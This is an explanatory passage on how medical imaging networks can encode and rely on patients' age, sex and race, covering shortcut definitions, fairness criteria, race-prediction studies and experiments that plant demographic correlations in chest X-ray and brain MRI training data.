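# Spurious correlations between patient demographics and diagnosis in medical imaging AI, and whether models can be audited for them

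## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to rely on a patient's age, sex or race?

Medical imaging AI is software that estimates whether a patient has a given disease from an image, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a picture of the retina. Most of this software uses deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on large collections of past images. These networks perform about as well as specialists on many tasks, and hospitals have begun to use them, for instance to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

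Networks can also predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from the same images. These are sensitive attributes, meaning patient characteristics that raise concerns about unequal treatment. Many diseases are more common at some ages or in one sex, so a network can improve its estimates by responding to the attribute as well as to the disease. Such a network might give a higher estimate for heart failure when a chest X-ray looks like an old person's, whatever the state of the heart. This can be statistically sound, but it can also make the network miss heart failure in young patients. An audit is a planned check for a specified fault in a model or its training data, so the fault has to be defined before the audit can begin. Researchers have defined reliance on a sensitive attribute in at least three ways.

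### How a network turns an image into a diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, set out the usual design. An encoder, which is a long stack of layers, turns the image into a list of numbers, the features; their network produces 1,024 of them. A single last layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If X is the image, the prediction is

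ŷ = f(e(X; θ); w)

where e is the encoder with its adjustable numbers θ, and f is the head with its weights w. Almost all of the adjustable numbers sit in the encoder.

Training requires images with labels, for example 1 for heart failure and 0 for its absence. The network computes a probability for each image, a formula (the loss) measures how far that probability is from the label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts θ and w slightly to lower the loss. After many such steps, the predictions fit the labels. Nobody specifies what heart failure looks like. The network learns to respond to an enlarged heart because doing so helps to lower the loss. If responding to thin bones also lowers the loss, because patients with thin bones tend to be old and old patients more often have heart failure, the network learns to do that too.

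A trained model encodes an attribute such as age if its features contain information about that attribute, and it relies on the attribute if its predictions depend on that information. A model can encode age without relying on it if its prediction head gives age-related features almost no weight. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) stress this distinction in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They add that even reliance may be justified, so whether it does harm must be established separately.

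A model's probability becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and the hospital acts on every patient who scores above it. Sick patients who score below the threshold are missed cases, and healthy patients who score above it are false alarms. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

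A model can have a similar AUROC for two groups but different error rates. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks to recognise X-rays with no abnormality and found no significant difference in AUROC between Black and White patients. But when the same threshold was used for both groups, the standard network was more likely to label Black patients as healthy than White patients, both when they were sick and when they were healthy. Studies of fairness therefore also look at the error-rate gap, the difference between groups in the share of sick patients missed or of healthy patients wrongly flagged.

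### The public X-ray collections and who is in them

Much of the research uses three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. All three remain in use, including in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues count 357,167 images in their version of MIMIC-CXR, 222,792 in CheXpert and 112,120 in the NIH collection.

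Software extracted the labels for these images from reports that radiologists had written in the course of care. Each collection has 14 labels, and in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert one of them is "No Finding", for an image without any diagnosed disease. *CheXclusion* (2020), an early comparison of error rates across patient groups, counts a disease as absent if the report lists it as uncertain or doesn't mention it.

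All three collections record age and sex, but the NIH collection has no information on race. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers have to link the X-rays to hospital admission records to get these details, and the link is incomplete. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) obtained age and sex for 94.6% of patients but race for only 79.0%. The mix of patients also differs. Yang and colleagues report that Black patients make up 15.6% of MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% of CheXpert, and that people over 80 make up 15 or 16% of both but 0.9% of the NIH collection.

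Differences in disease rates between groups matter most for diagnosis. The figures below, from Zhang and colleagues, give the percentage of images in each age group that carry a label.

| Age | No Finding, MIMIC-CXR | No Finding, CheXpert | Collapsed lung, MIMIC-CXR | Collapsed lung, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 63.4 | 20.5 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| 40–60 | 45.5 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 60–80 | 31.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
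| Over 80 | 22.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

A skew is a difference between groups in how common a diagnosis is within a dataset. The largest skews are by age. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) appears in 17.2% of images of patients under 60 and 29.8% of images of patients 60 or older, and an enlarged heart appears in 15.3% and 24.0% of images of the same groups. There are also skews by race in MIMIC-CXR, where 4.0% of White patients' images are labeled as showing a collapsed lung, compared with 1.8% of Black patients' images. The age skew for effusion is slight in the NIH collection, where Brown and colleagues found a mean age of 51.3 among patients with effusion and 48.2 among those without it.

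Age, sex and race are also correlated with one another. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) reports that Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients in CheXpert, and two to five years younger in MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, 60% of Black patients are women, compared with 43% of White patients. An apparent skew by race may therefore be partly a skew by age or sex.

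### When is a correlation a shortcut?

The last two columns of the table show why a skew can mislead. At Stanford, images of patients under 40 carry the collapsed-lung label 2.5 times as often as images of patients over 80. In Boston, they carry it about 1.2 times as often. A network trained at Stanford could improve its predictions there by raising its estimate for every young-looking chest, but the same rule would cause false alarms in young patients in Boston. This link between age and diagnosis is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is used. A shortcut is a prediction rule based on such a correlation instead of signs of disease.

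Shortcuts need not involve demographics. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found that a network for detecting collapsed lung reached an AUROC of 0.85 when the test patients with the condition already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it, and 0.77 when none of them did. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) cites pneumonia models that responded to the markers that portable scanners in intensive care leave on images.

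Few people would defend a diagnosis that rests on a drain or a scanner marker. Age is harder to judge because aging makes many diseases more likely, and the definitions in the literature conflict here. The risk of heart failure, for example, rises with age for biological reasons. Suppose a network learns this at a general hospital and is then used at a heart clinic, where family doctors refer younger patients only if their symptoms are alarming, so heart failure is equally common among the clinic's young and old patients.

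Jabbour and colleagues judge a model's use of a correlation by whether that correlation holds in other populations. They accept that some do. Older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia in general, for example, and a model may properly learn this. At the heart clinic, age is no longer linked to heart failure, so a model that still relies on age is taking a shortcut. Their own heart failure experiments treat being over 63 as this kind of attribute. Whether a model is taking a shortcut therefore depends partly on where it will be used, and no one can judge it without knowing that.

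Yang and colleagues describe shortcuts as correlations that have "no real clinical basis". Taken literally, this description would not count reliance on age as a shortcut at either hospital, because age has a real clinical basis that remains when the patients change. But they also note that sex is a cause of breast cancer, and that in such cases the aim should be to match the model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect. A network that exaggerated the effect of age would fail this test even though age belongs in the diagnosis. Applying the test requires knowing the size of the true effect, which is harder for race because race may act on disease indirectly, for example through income, and the strength of that path can vary by place and period. Asking whether race has a clinical basis therefore partly repeats Jabbour and colleagues' question.

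Brown and colleagues redefine a shortcut by its consequences, whatever its cause, as an effect of the attribute on the model that worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. Suppose an auditor reduces the age information in the heart-failure network. If accuracy barely falls while the gap in errors between old and young shrinks, age was a shortcut, even if age has a biological link to heart failure. If accuracy falls considerably, age was not a shortcut. They describe two ways in which a cause of disease can still lead to a shortcut. The correlation may be real but not hold where the model is used, or the model may stereotype patients by giving the attribute too much weight at the expense of more direct evidence in the image.

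So a single network can be taking a shortcut by one definition but not by another. An auditor can apply Brown and colleagues' definition with the data at hand, without working out what causes what. But each auditor has to decide what counts as a considerable improvement, so two auditors with identical measurements can disagree. The answer also depends on whose data they use to measure performance, since age improves the network's performance at the general hospital and worsens it at the clinic. Jabbour and colleagues' definition comes closest to the harm that patients would suffer, but it requires information about a population that the developers may never have seen.

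### The same model at two hospitals

Some arithmetic makes the dependence on place exact. Suppose that heart failure affects 40% of older and 10% of younger patients in the training data, and that some sign in the image doubles the odds of disease. Odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the evidence:

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

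If 40% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease, and a sign in the image doubles the odds of it, the same sign implies different probabilities for the two groups. For an older patient, the odds rise from 2/3 to 4/3, a probability of about 57%. For a younger patient, they rise from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of about 18%. A network that has fitted its training data well will give these two probabilities, and both are correct. If it gave both patients the same probability, it would be wrong about at least one of them.

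Suppose the same network is used at a hospital where 25% of both groups have heart failure. Every patient's odds of heart failure are then 1/3 before the sign is considered. The sign doubles the odds to 2/3, so the correct probability is 40% for both old and young patients. The network still gives 57% for old patients and 18% for young ones, because the network itself has not changed.

If the training data contain equal numbers of older and younger patients, the overall rate in those data is 25%, and a network that ignores age, by comparison, outputs 40% whenever the sign is present.

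| | Correct answer | Network that uses age | Network that ignores age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, older patient | 57% | 57% | 40% |
| Training hospital, younger patient | 18% | 18% | 40% |
| Second hospital, older patient | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| Second hospital, younger patient | 40% | 18% | 40% |

Each network is right about both patients at one hospital, but the network that uses age is wrong about both at the other. An auditor who examined only that network's inner workings would find the same reliance on age at both hospitals. Whether that reliance is correct or harmful depends on how common the disease is in each age group where the network is used.

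The example optimistically assumes that the sign is equally informative in old and young patients. Diseases can look different in different groups, and Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, point out that anatomy can make a diagnosis easier in one group than in another. The example's move between unlike populations is realistic. *The Case for Local AI Development*, on software that screens former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, describes accuracy as falling predictably when patients differ from those in the training data, often by different amounts in different groups.

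### What counts as fair when disease rates differ

"Unfair" also needs a definition, particularly because Brown and colleagues use it to define "shortcut". Most work on medical images compares groups using one of three criteria. In these criteria, A is the patient's group, Y is the true diagnosis and Ŷ is the model's prediction.

- **Independence**, or demographic parity: Ŷ does not depend on A. The model flags the same share of every group.
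- **Separation**, or equalized odds: Ŷ does not depend on A among patients with the same Y. The model misses the same share of the sick in every group, and wrongly flags the same share of the healthy.
- **Sufficiency**: Y does not depend on A among patients with the same Ŷ. A score of 40% means the same chance of disease whichever group the patient belongs to.

Independence suits diagnosis less well than it suits decisions such as hiring, where the usual complaint is that one group gets fewer favourable answers. Ricci Lara and colleagues imagine two groups of 20 patients, with 8 sick in one and 4 in the other, and a model that makes no mistakes. It flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it fails independence. To pass, it would have to miss sick patients in the first group or flag healthy ones in the second. The same model satisfies separation, because it finds all the sick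 patients in both groups and flags nobody else.

Separation has become usual where disease rates really differ, mainly because it compares sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy, so a true difference in prevalence does not by itself count against the model. It also measures errors that affect patients. Yang and colleagues focus on the error they consider worse in a screening tool, passing a sick patient as healthy, and require only that its rate be equal across groups. This weaker requirement is called equal opportunity. Brown and colleagues choose separation for age because age may cause many of the findings their networks look for. They think independence may be the better choice where an attribute has no known link to the disease, or where it is a social construct, as they consider race to be.

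When disease rates differ between groups, a model cannot satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency all at once. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* sets out proofs that, in this case, a model can satisfy both independence and separation only if its predictions are useless, and that it cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Zhang and colleagues note that sufficiency also conflicts with separation for any model that makes mistakes, citing earlier proofs for models that output a probability.

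The two hospitals show how that conflict arises. Suppose doctors act on any estimate above 50%. At the training hospital, an older patient's odds of disease before imaging are 2/3, so the estimate passes 50% if the evidence in the image multiplies those odds by more than 1.5. A younger patient's odds are 1/9, so the factor must be more than 9. If the disease is equally visible in both groups, the network that uses age misses a larger share of sick younger patients than of sick older ones, although every probability it gives is correct. It satisfies sufficiency but violates separation. The network that ignores age requires a factor of more than 3 for everyone, so its error rates are equal across the groups, but its probabilities are wrong for both. At the second hospital, 3 is the correct threshold for all patients, so the network that ignores age meets both criteria and the network that uses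 age meets neither.

Separation has its own weakness because it treats the recorded diagnosis as the truth. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, a paper on a model that predicts how long patients live after surgery, advises against criteria of this type when the recorded outcome may be biased. This concern also applies to chest X-rays. A radiologist working with Zhang and colleagues read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the labelling software had marked "No Finding" and agreed with the software on only 64.1% of them. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it did by age, and it was lowest for patients over 80, the group in which their networks also performed worst. Some of the measured gap between old and young may therefore come from the labels, and equal error rates on those labels would not guarantee equal error rates on the patients' true diagnoses.

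## Can a network read age, sex and race from a medical image, and from what?

A network can use age, sex or race as a shortcut only if the image carries information about it. There was never much doubt that images carry information about age and sex. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays that distinguished women from men almost perfectly and reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 for age in two of three datasets. A heat map for one woman's X-ray highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. It was more surprising that networks could also detect race, because radiologists have mostly assumed that it doesn't show on a scan.

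### Race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

The main evidence comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022). Using nine datasets of X-rays, CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) and mammograms, they trained ordinary networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks chose between Asian, Black and White for chest X-rays, and between Black and White for the other images. The table gives the AUROCs for identifying Black patients.

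| Training images | Patients | Test at the same source | Test elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96 Stanford, 0.98 Atlanta |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford (CheXpert) | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96 Boston, 0.97 Atlanta |
| Chest X-rays, Atlanta (Emory) | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 Boston, 0.97 Stanford |
| Chest CT, US lung screening trial | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 Atlanta, 0.90 Stanford |
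| Neck X-rays, Atlanta | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | – |
| Mammograms, Atlanta | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The article also gives 0.91 for hand X-rays in a different table. On chest X-rays, the scores for Asian and White patients were close to those for Black patients. The lowest scores, about 0.91, came when networks trained in Boston or at Stanford identified Asian patients in Atlanta.

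The external tests are the most informative part of the table because they help show whether a network has learned only a local cue, such as the way one clinic with mostly Black patients marks its films. Such a cue would be useless in another city, yet the Boston network did as well in Atlanta as in Boston. The tests can't rule out patterns of health or care that are common across American hospitals, since those would carry over. Jabbour and colleagues had obtained only 0.66 for race on 1,296 X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues tentatively attributed to how that team reused layers trained on other datasets.

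Gichoya and colleagues contrast these scores with radiologists' inability to do the task, but they present that inability as common understanding rather than a measured result. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) are more careful in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, where they write that nobody has trained radiologists for this task or shown that they can do it. Trained radiologists might do better than people assume. Even so, a radiologist who reviews a model's output today cannot tell from the image that the model has treated a patient as Black or White.

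### Explanations that fall short

Gichoya and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways. They predicted race from a suspected cause alone, to see whether this was as accurate as predicting it from the image. They also removed the suspected cause or held it constant, and checked whether the image network got worse at predicting race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes the methods more fully.

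Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55 in CheXpert, barely better than guessing. Among patients with a similar index, the image networks still scored between 0.92 and 0.99. But the index only relates weight to height. It doesn't record where fat and muscle sit on the body, which an X-ray partly shows. On mammograms, breast density predicted race with an AUROC of 0.54, and density together with age reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

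Disease is a more plausible explanation, because some conditions are more common among Black patients. The diagnostic labels alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. When Gichoya and colleagues used only images labelled "No Finding", the network still identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.95. That label is unreliable, though, and the 14 diagnostic labels don't record how severe a disease is. After training on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease rates across races, however, the network's AUROC was only 0.75, a result the article lists without discussing. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the fall, but disease could still contribute more than the other tests suggest.

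Age, sex, disease and body size together gave at most 0.65 in the Emory data, where the images gave more than 0.95. A rough calculation shows why modest differences between groups cannot produce scores like that. By the counts of Burns and colleagues, 63% of Black patients and 50% of White patients in MIMIC-CXR are women. A network that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would tell Black patients from White ones with

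AUROC = 0.5 + (0.63 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.565

To test whether the network relied on bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients, the researchers capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% of the maximum, which flattens the detail in bone. The AUROC for identifying Black patients stayed at 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 in CheXpert. The researchers acknowledge they couldn't check how much bone remained visible.

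They also considered whether networks detect the accumulated effect of discrimination on health. If so, race should be easier to read in older patients, who have experienced discrimination for longer. They found no appreciable difference between age groups. This counts against slow accumulation, but not against effects that begin in childhood.

The remaining tests altered the images. The researchers trained and tested networks on images passed through either a low-pass filter, which keeps broad light and dark shapes and discards fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which does the reverse. The networks could still predict race from low-pass images until these were badly blurred, and from high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better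 than chance. Adding noise to the test images lowered the scores to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered the scores to between 0.64 and 0.72. These drops may overstate the loss of information, because the network had trained on clean images.

The signal for race was also spread across the chest X-ray. Banerjee and colleagues divided each image into nine squares. Blacking out any one of them left the AUROC for identifying White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on a single square gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Parts of the image outside the lungs were more useful for predicting race than the lungs.

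These results suggest that the image contains the same information in many forms, which limits what removing any one of them can establish. If race can still be read after the bones are faded, bone is not necessary for reading it, but the original network may still have used bone when it was visible.

### Where the signal could come from instead

One possible source is how staff take the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) as evidence that factors such as view position contribute heavily to race prediction. View position is the direction in which the beam crosses the chest. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front instead of from behind, so a group that arrives at hospital sicker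 will have a different mix of views.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. Its developers compared X-rays from White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95% confidence, and found a marked difference in how often the X-rays counted as normal. They conclude that race prediction rests largely on non-biological factors. The comparison does not establish this, because the classifier may not use the difference they found.

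Scanner settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues restricted their data to one scanner model, one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks that saw the full images scored 0.99 for race, the same as without these restrictions. The study did not restrict view position, so it does not test that part of Lotter's account.

Burns and colleagues also predicted race without using the layout of the image, from only the share of its pixels that had each shade of grey. Within single sources, their decision-tree models scored between 0.58 and 0.74. The best score on the pooled data was 0.77, but this could partly come from differences between hospitals, which vary in their share of Black patients and may vary in their typical shades of grey. The overall mix of greys therefore contains some of the information about race, though far from all of it, and depends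 on the patient's build as well as on the equipment.

A network can also seem to read race when it is reading something else. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) showed this with heart ultrasound videos. The network, trained at Stanford, recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Its age estimates were off by an average of 7.4 years at Stanford and 9.3 at Cedars-Sinai. Its AUROC for race was only 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

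They then selected training patients so that sex was correlated with race. At a setting of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. As the setting approached 100%, the score for race climbed to about 0.85, roughly what the network could achieve for sex. Tying race to age had the same effect. Tying race to sex or age did little to help the network predict sex or age. A network that reads only sex could not score 0.85 for race unless sex was also correlated with race among the test patients, so such a score depends on the dataset as much as on the image.

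This mechanism is hard to extend to chest X-rays, where age, sex, disease and body size explained little of the result. The confounders would have to be strong ones that the hospitals had not recorded. Duffy and colleagues decline to generalise beyond ultrasound.

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison using heart MRI in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*. They matched 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, by age and sex, and used images from a single scanner. A network told the two groups apart with 96% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), which differences in age, sex or scanner cannot explain. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91% when they blurred the heart and kept the rest. Their heat maps peaked in the heart in only 6% of test images, in other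 parts of the body (such as the fat under the skin) in 42%, and on image artefacts in 50%. The Black participants had a somewhat higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9), which may partly explain why fat was informative.

Medical images also contain information about social circumstances. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, predicted a patient's type of insurance, a rough indicator of income in the United States, with an AUROC of about 0.70 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 in CheXpert. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached 0.70 for insurance and suspected that their network was inferring it from age. Chen and colleagues think demographics are an unlikely explanation, based on models that predicted insurance from age, race and sex alone. The signal also remained when they trained on a single racial group.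 They conjecture that equipment or differences in care may be the source. *AI alignment in medical imaging* still describes the exact mechanisms of demographic prediction as unclear. That is fair for race, but known differences in anatomy explain much of how networks predict age and sex.

### Why the source matters for an audit

If race were readable only because of exposure settings or view position, a hospital could standardise them, or an auditor could compare groups within one view and one setting. A model that then behaved differently would have been responding to how staff took the images, and the fix would not affect anything a doctor needs to see. A hospital cannot do the same with anatomy, because removing breast tissue or ageing bones from a chest X-ray would change the image that the diagnosis depends on. Gichoya and colleagues found that race became hard to read only after they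 had degraded the images so severely that they would expect diagnosis to suffer too.

An image artefact can depend on both the equipment and the patient's anatomy. Some of the MRI artefacts that Lee and colleagues describe are faint echoes of the patient's skin and fat, which arise as the body interacts with the magnetic field, so using the same scanner for everyone does not remove them.

Cropping works when the task needs only a small part of the image. Lee and colleagues studied software that outlines the heart, so they could discard nearly everything else. Training the software on cropped images narrowed the gap in outline quality between Black and White participants but did not close it, even though race was almost unreadable from those images. The gains are smaller for chest X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen trained a diagnostic network on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, and measured how well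 its features revealed race. Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs left the AUROC for race at 0.64 on Boston images and lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 on Stanford images, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and their immediate surroundings lowered the Stanford figure further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUROC there from 0.74 to 0.70.

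### What "race" means as a label

The networks learned to predict the race entered in a patient's hospital record. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, formed by how people identify themselves and how others see them. They chose self-reported race because discrimination follows social identity rather than ancestry, which doctors rarely know. They also cite research that finds more genetic variation within races than between them.

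The racial categories are coarse. "Asian" covers patients with ancestors from India, China and the Philippines. The study left out Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few. Race was unknown for 15% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28% in CheXpert. Duffy and colleagues add that racial categories have no objective definition and vary by time and place, so "Black" in the British MRI study and "Black" in Atlanta may not describe similar populations.

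A high AUROC therefore shows that something in the image correlates with the label, but not what it is. It could reflect an inherited trait, but it could equally reflect diet, work, untreated illness or the kind of hospital people can reach. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 41% of the Black group and 25% of the White group had chronic kidney disease, and 71% and 60%, respectively, had high blood pressure. Both can alter the heart, and Duffy and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to social conditions. Networks can also predict insurance type from a chest X-ray with some accuracy, even though it is not a biological property.

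### Predicting race is not diagnosing disease

Nearly all of these networks were trained to predict race, age, sex or insurance, so training favored the use of any cue in the image that helped. A diagnostic network benefits from the same cues only where the attribute correlates with the disease in its training data and helps predict the disease beyond what the visible signs of illness show. Researchers have also predicted race from the features of diagnostic networks, but this too is evidence only that the networks encode race, not that they rely on it for diagnosis.

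Gichoya and colleagues go further in their discussion and write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different groups. They base this on earlier reports of unequal error rates, and state that their own study established no new disparities. None of their experiments measured whether a diagnosis changed with the racial information in the image. Sutariya and Petersen conclude more narrowly that a model's ability to identify race does not imply that it uses race when it diagnoses disease. The race-prediction experiments show that a network could use this information. Testing whether it does requires a different experiment, in which researchers control how strongly the attribute and the disease are correlated in the training data and measure how the diagnoses change.

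## Do networks exploit a demographic correlation when researchers plant one?

Researchers can test whether a network will use a demographic correlation by selecting training images so that an attribute correlates with the diagnosis. For example, they might choose mostly men with the disease and mostly women without it. They train a network on these images as usual, then test it on patients among whom the correlation is absent or reversed. If the network responds only to signs of disease, it should do about equally well on every test set, but if it also responds to sex, it will do worse when the correlation is absent and worse still when it is reversed. Comparing two hospitals can't isolate the cause this way, because hospitals differ in many ways at once.

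In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) planted a correlation between patient demographics and pleural effusion in CheXpert. In the training set, 90% of images with effusion came from patients of one sex and age group, and 90% of images without it came from patients of the other sex and age group. The network classified 82.6% of images correctly when the test set had the same skew, 64.0% when it had no skew and 42.6% when the skew was reversed, which is worse than guessing.

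A rough calculation shows what happened. Let c be the network's accuracy on patients who fit the planted pattern, and d its accuracy on patients who don't. Then

0.9c + 0.1d = 82.6%

0.1c + 0.9d = 42.6%

which gives c ≈ 88% and d ≈ 38%. On a balanced test set the accuracy should be the average of the two, 63%, and the measured value was 64.0%. (The calculation ignores patients who fit the pattern in sex but not in age.) So the same network was right about most patients who fit the pattern and wrong about most who didn't, and its overall score depended on how many of each the test set contained.

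A low score on the reversed set doesn't by itself show that the network exploited the planted correlation. If the training data contain few women with the disease, the network may fail on such women because it never learned what the disease looks like in them. Researchers therefore train a comparison network on unskewed data of similar size. Some also check how well the disease score predicts the demographic attribute, since a network that only lacked examples would not be expected to give men high scores and women low ones.

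### Heart failure and pneumonia on chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues used both checks. Their main dataset covers 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure admitted to a large hospital in 2017 and 2018. At least two clinicians reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays and rated how likely heart failure and pneumonia were, so these labels don't depend on software that reads reports.

In these patients, networks trained to predict the attributes reached AUROCs of 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more, and 0.97 for a pacemaker. The AUROC for age was only 0.72, lower than in the much larger public collections.

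The researchers then made one attribute at a time correlate perfectly with the diagnosis in the training data. In the sex experiment, every woman in the training set had heart failure and no man did. Among the 111 test patients, heart failure was unrelated to any of the attributes. They repeated the experiment on the two public collections, with pneumonia as the diagnosis and 1,000 test patients. Performance fell sharply on all three datasets when the planted correlation was with sex.

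| Dataset | Diagnosis | AUROC, unskewed training | AUROC, training skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure patients | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Among the respiratory failure patients, skews by body mass index and race also caused significant falls, but the fall for age could have been due to chance (p = 0.20) and a pacemaker skew caused none. The race result is based on very few people, since only about 1% of the 679 training cases had heart failure. In the public collections, the falls were significant for every attribute tried, including age and, in MIMIC-CXR, marital status and insurance.

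Perfect skew is a peculiar test. If every woman in the training data has heart failure and no man does, "heart failure" and "female" are the same label, and nothing in the data favours the rule that the researchers want. The experiment therefore shows which rule is easier to learn. For sex the answer was clear: in a later comparison of training methods, the skewed network's heart failure score separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.92, and patients with heart failure from those without it with only 0.59. (That differs from the 0.66 in the table, but with 111 test patients the uncertainty around 0.59 runs from 0.46 to 0.70.)

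### Training in two stages

Jabbour and colleagues also tried a remedy that splits training into two stages. In the first stage, they trained the whole network on the public collections and then on pneumonia in the respiratory failure patients, where they assumed no link between pneumonia and the attribute. In the second, they froze the encoder and trained only the head on the skewed heart failure data. The encoder therefore never learned from the skewed labels, and the head could only reweight the encoder's features. The approach imitates doctors, who look for some of the same signs, such as fluid in the lungs, when they consider either disease.

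The table gives the results for training data skewed towards older patients, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how well the same heart failure score predicted age.

| Training | AUROC for heart failure | AUROC for age |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on skewed data | 0.66 (0.54–0.77) | 0.81 |
| Public collections first, then all layers | 0.71 (0.59–0.82) | 0.79 |
| Public collections first, then head only | 0.78 (0.67–0.87) | 0.77 |
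| Public collections and pneumonia first, then head only | 0.84 (0.73–0.92) | 0.73 |

Most of the gain, from 0.66 to 0.78, came without the pneumonia stage. The full method beat ordinary training for all five attributes. The differences were significant in a paired comparison on the same test patients, even though the intervals for age overlap slightly.

But the networks still relied on the attribute. Because age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set, a score based purely on signs of heart failure should predict age with an AUROC near 0.5. The remedy lowered that AUROC only to 0.73. For sex, the treated network's score still predicted sex (0.84) better than heart failure (0.73). This would be expected if an encoder trained on ordinary X-rays already holds features that correlate with sex, because the head can give those features weight. The method also needs a related diagnosis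 that has little skew itself. When the researchers strongly tied pneumonia to an artificial image filter as well, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Sex and race in brain scans

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in Alzheimer's disease, using MRI scans of the brain, from which doctors generally can't tell a patient's sex or race by eye. The scans came from three collections: ADNI, which follows people with and without Alzheimer's disease; OASIS-3 (healthy people and people in cognitive decline); and the Human Connectome Project (healthy people). Two types of network predicted sex with F1 scores of at least 0.87 in all three. (F1 combines the share of a group that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right; 1 is perfect.) For race, F1 was at least 0.97 for White participants and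 between 0.77 and 0.93 for Black participants, of whom there were far fewer.

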